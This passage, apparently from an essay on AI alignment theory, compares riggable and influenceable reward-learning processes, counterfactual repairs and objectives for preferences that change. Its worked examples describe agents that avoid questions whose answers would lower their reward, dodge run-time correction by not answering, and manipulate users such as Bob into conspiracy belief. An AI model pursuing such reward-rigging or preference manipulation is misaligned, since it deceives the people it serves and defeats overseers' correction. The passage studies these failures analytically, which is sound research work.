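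An ordinary agent used this process unchanged, while a counterfactual agent used the repaired version. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to go straight to the mother, so the correct function was always the one she would name. Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, and ran each setup 1,000 times.

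| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Visit the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
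| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Visit the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but R_B becomes certain only when it hears her say it. It spends five moves asking a pointless question, while the counterfactual agent reaches the money in one move.

The second row is another form of the cake-or-death problem. If the agent doesn't ask, it can value the money at 1/2 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, the money would become worthless and it could get at most 1 point for the stethoscope, minus the penalty for its moves. It therefore avoids a question whose answer it knows, and scores −0.1 by the function both parents would have named.

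In the third row, the process is unriggable but influenceable, and the agent chooses the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, it follows the wrong advice and scores −0.3, so its overall average is 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45.

Some of these results are stronger evidence against the ordinary agent than others. The mother's answer is correct only because the designers chose visiting her as the default. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent's 5.2 in the third row would have been its true score. The second row doesn't depend on that choice, because both parents would have said the same thing. We could have calculated every figure in the table by hand. The 1,000 runs show that a standard learning algorithm finds these policies, but not how often larger systems would meet situations like these.

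Armstrong and colleagues also give a purely algebraic repair, which adds correcting terms to the reward functions after each action until the process is unriggable. In their example, one action fixes the reward function as R, while after another action an observation determines whether it is R or R′. If the first action is the default, the repair leaves its reward function unchanged. After the other action, the two possible functions become 3/2·R − 1/2·R′ and 1/2·R + 1/2·R′. The average is R in both cases, as the rule requires, but the machine again pursues mixtures that nobody proposed.

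### What each design asks of its designers

The factual model gives more protection, but designers have to specify more in advance. If the correct reward function is the one a parent would name, designers have to define "parent" and "asking" in terms the machine can apply to its environment. A machine with a loose definition might count a recording of the mother's voice as the mother. The counterfactual repair needs a default policy and a model of the world as well as these definitions.

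Designers also have to supply η, the link between facts and reward functions, because observation alone doesn't establish what people prefer. The commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* warned that if the machine's actions can clearly affect which reward function it ends up with, a prior that rules this out may include odd beliefs about the environment, which could make the machine behave unsafely or inefficiently.

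Designers can test whether a learning process is unriggable by comparing expected reward functions under different policies, even if they think there is no fact about which function is correct. But a process that passes this test may still be easy to manipulate, as the chess player example shows.

Neither condition fits well with letting people correct a machine while it is running. Suppose the child must follow the mother's most recent answer. She says "banker" on Monday, but on Tuesday she learns more about banking and is about to change her mind. The child can keep R_B by not answering the phone. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. Designers can treat the mother's later opinion as a fact, namely what she would say on Tuesday if nobody interfered. But they must then specify in advance which later opinions count,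 and an omission would bring back the problem of fully updated deference. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

### Preferences that change

Both designs work best if there is something stable to learn. The parents in the example have their answers ready before the child asks, and θ in an assistance game keeps the same value throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, θ stands for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change at every step, and the machine's actions can affect how:

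T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This gives the probability of moving to state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after the machine takes action a. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores actions at all times, even when the person is in a different cognitive state.

One example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist; otherwise, he returns to his natural state.

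| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's score in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's score as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, it gets 30 points over three steps by leaving him alone and 100 points (−100 + 100 + 100) by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two cognitive states, a system that maximizes satisfaction in this way will influence someone if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead.

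A defender of the factual model could reply that Bob's cognitive state θ at each moment is just another fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues answer that including θ in the state doesn't determine which version of Bob should judge what happens. A system could know exactly how Bob would evaluate everything in each state and still not know whether to convert him, just as the machine knew everything about the smoker except which of his desires to serve.

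The researchers compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation can pay within one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in preferences that she would have outgrown |
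| Natural shifts | The person she would have been at each step without the machine | Gives up on helping her improve, and can still favor harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favor clickbait, and limits what the machine can do |
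| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designer selects | Requires the designer to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the machine at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective is close to the counterfactual repair, because both rely on what would have happened without the machine's interference. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows the objective's limits. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will never pursue this ambition unless an AI assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition. The assistant can't influence that standard, but by that standard it should still turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable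 he becomes.

A rule that uses only the mathematical structure of a problem faces a more general difficulty. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with Bob's original preferences and with Diana's later ones, but no objective defined on the numbers alone can do both. To treat the two cases differently, designers have to include something about conspiracy theories and exercise that the numbers leave out.

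These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that we can say what doing nothing means, which is difficult for a recommender system that has to show people something. But Carroll and colleagues give the machine complete knowledge of people's reward functions and how they change, so better inference wouldn't prevent these failures.

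### Preferences that the question creates

Preferences may be even less settled than in Bob's case. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences while answering or choosing. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

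This matters for the two conditions because asking one parent a question in different ways can have the same effect as choosing which of the two parents to ask. Suppose a mother would say "banker" if the child first mentioned salaries and "doctor" if the child first mentioned helping people. If the child accepts either answer, no single reward function is correct in that world, and the earlier proof shows that the process is influenceable. The process may still be unriggable if the child can't predict the effect of each question, but a child who has learned how the mother responds can choose the answer, so better knowledge of people makes such a process easier to rig.

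One response is to influence how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system infers a reward function from people's comparisons of its behavior. The system needs a model of how people compare behaviors, for instance by total reward or by how far each falls short of the best available. The paper tries to get people to express their preferences as the chosen model assumes. This makes sense if, as the paper supposes, a ground-truth reward function exists and only the reports are unreliable. But if people form some of their preferences while answering, the intervention could change the preferences it is meant to help measure.

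*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation but impulsively how long to stay. An algorithm that optimizes for time spent responds to both decisions. The paper examines how much foresight she needs to align the algorithm with her interests. Unlike the person in an assistance game, she has to account for her impulses and for an algorithm that benefits from them.

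Two other papers extend the problem from individuals to groups. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that alignment should be a dynamic, social process rather than a fixed target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalized assistants target a user's currently inferred preferences. It studies how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social ties and differences between people.

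Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose to limit how. They criticize ParetoUD as too cautious, since doing nothing always satisfies it. In their framework, a system estimates a person's true well-being over time and tries to increase it, subject to constraints on how it changes her. One constraint concerns conflict between layers of her preferences, such as short-term wants, goals and values. If D(θₜ, sₜ) measures the conflict at time t, given her preferences θₜ and her situation sₜ, the total must stay below a tolerance ε:

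Σ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here γ is a number no greater than 1 that can reduce the weight of later conflicts. Another constraint requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, not regret too much of what happened.

The proposal combines the two designs. As in the factual model, true well-being is a hidden fact that the system has to estimate. As in Armstrong's rules, constraints restrict movement, but here they apply to the person's values instead of the machine's beliefs about them. Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure D and where to set ε. Once Bob is a contented conspiracy theorist, he may have no inner conflict and no regrets, so he could satisfy both constraints. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to be free of manipulation and beliefs to stay well grounded, which would presumably rule out his conversion. But a designer would then have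 to define manipulation, which Armstrong's rules were meant to make unnecessary.
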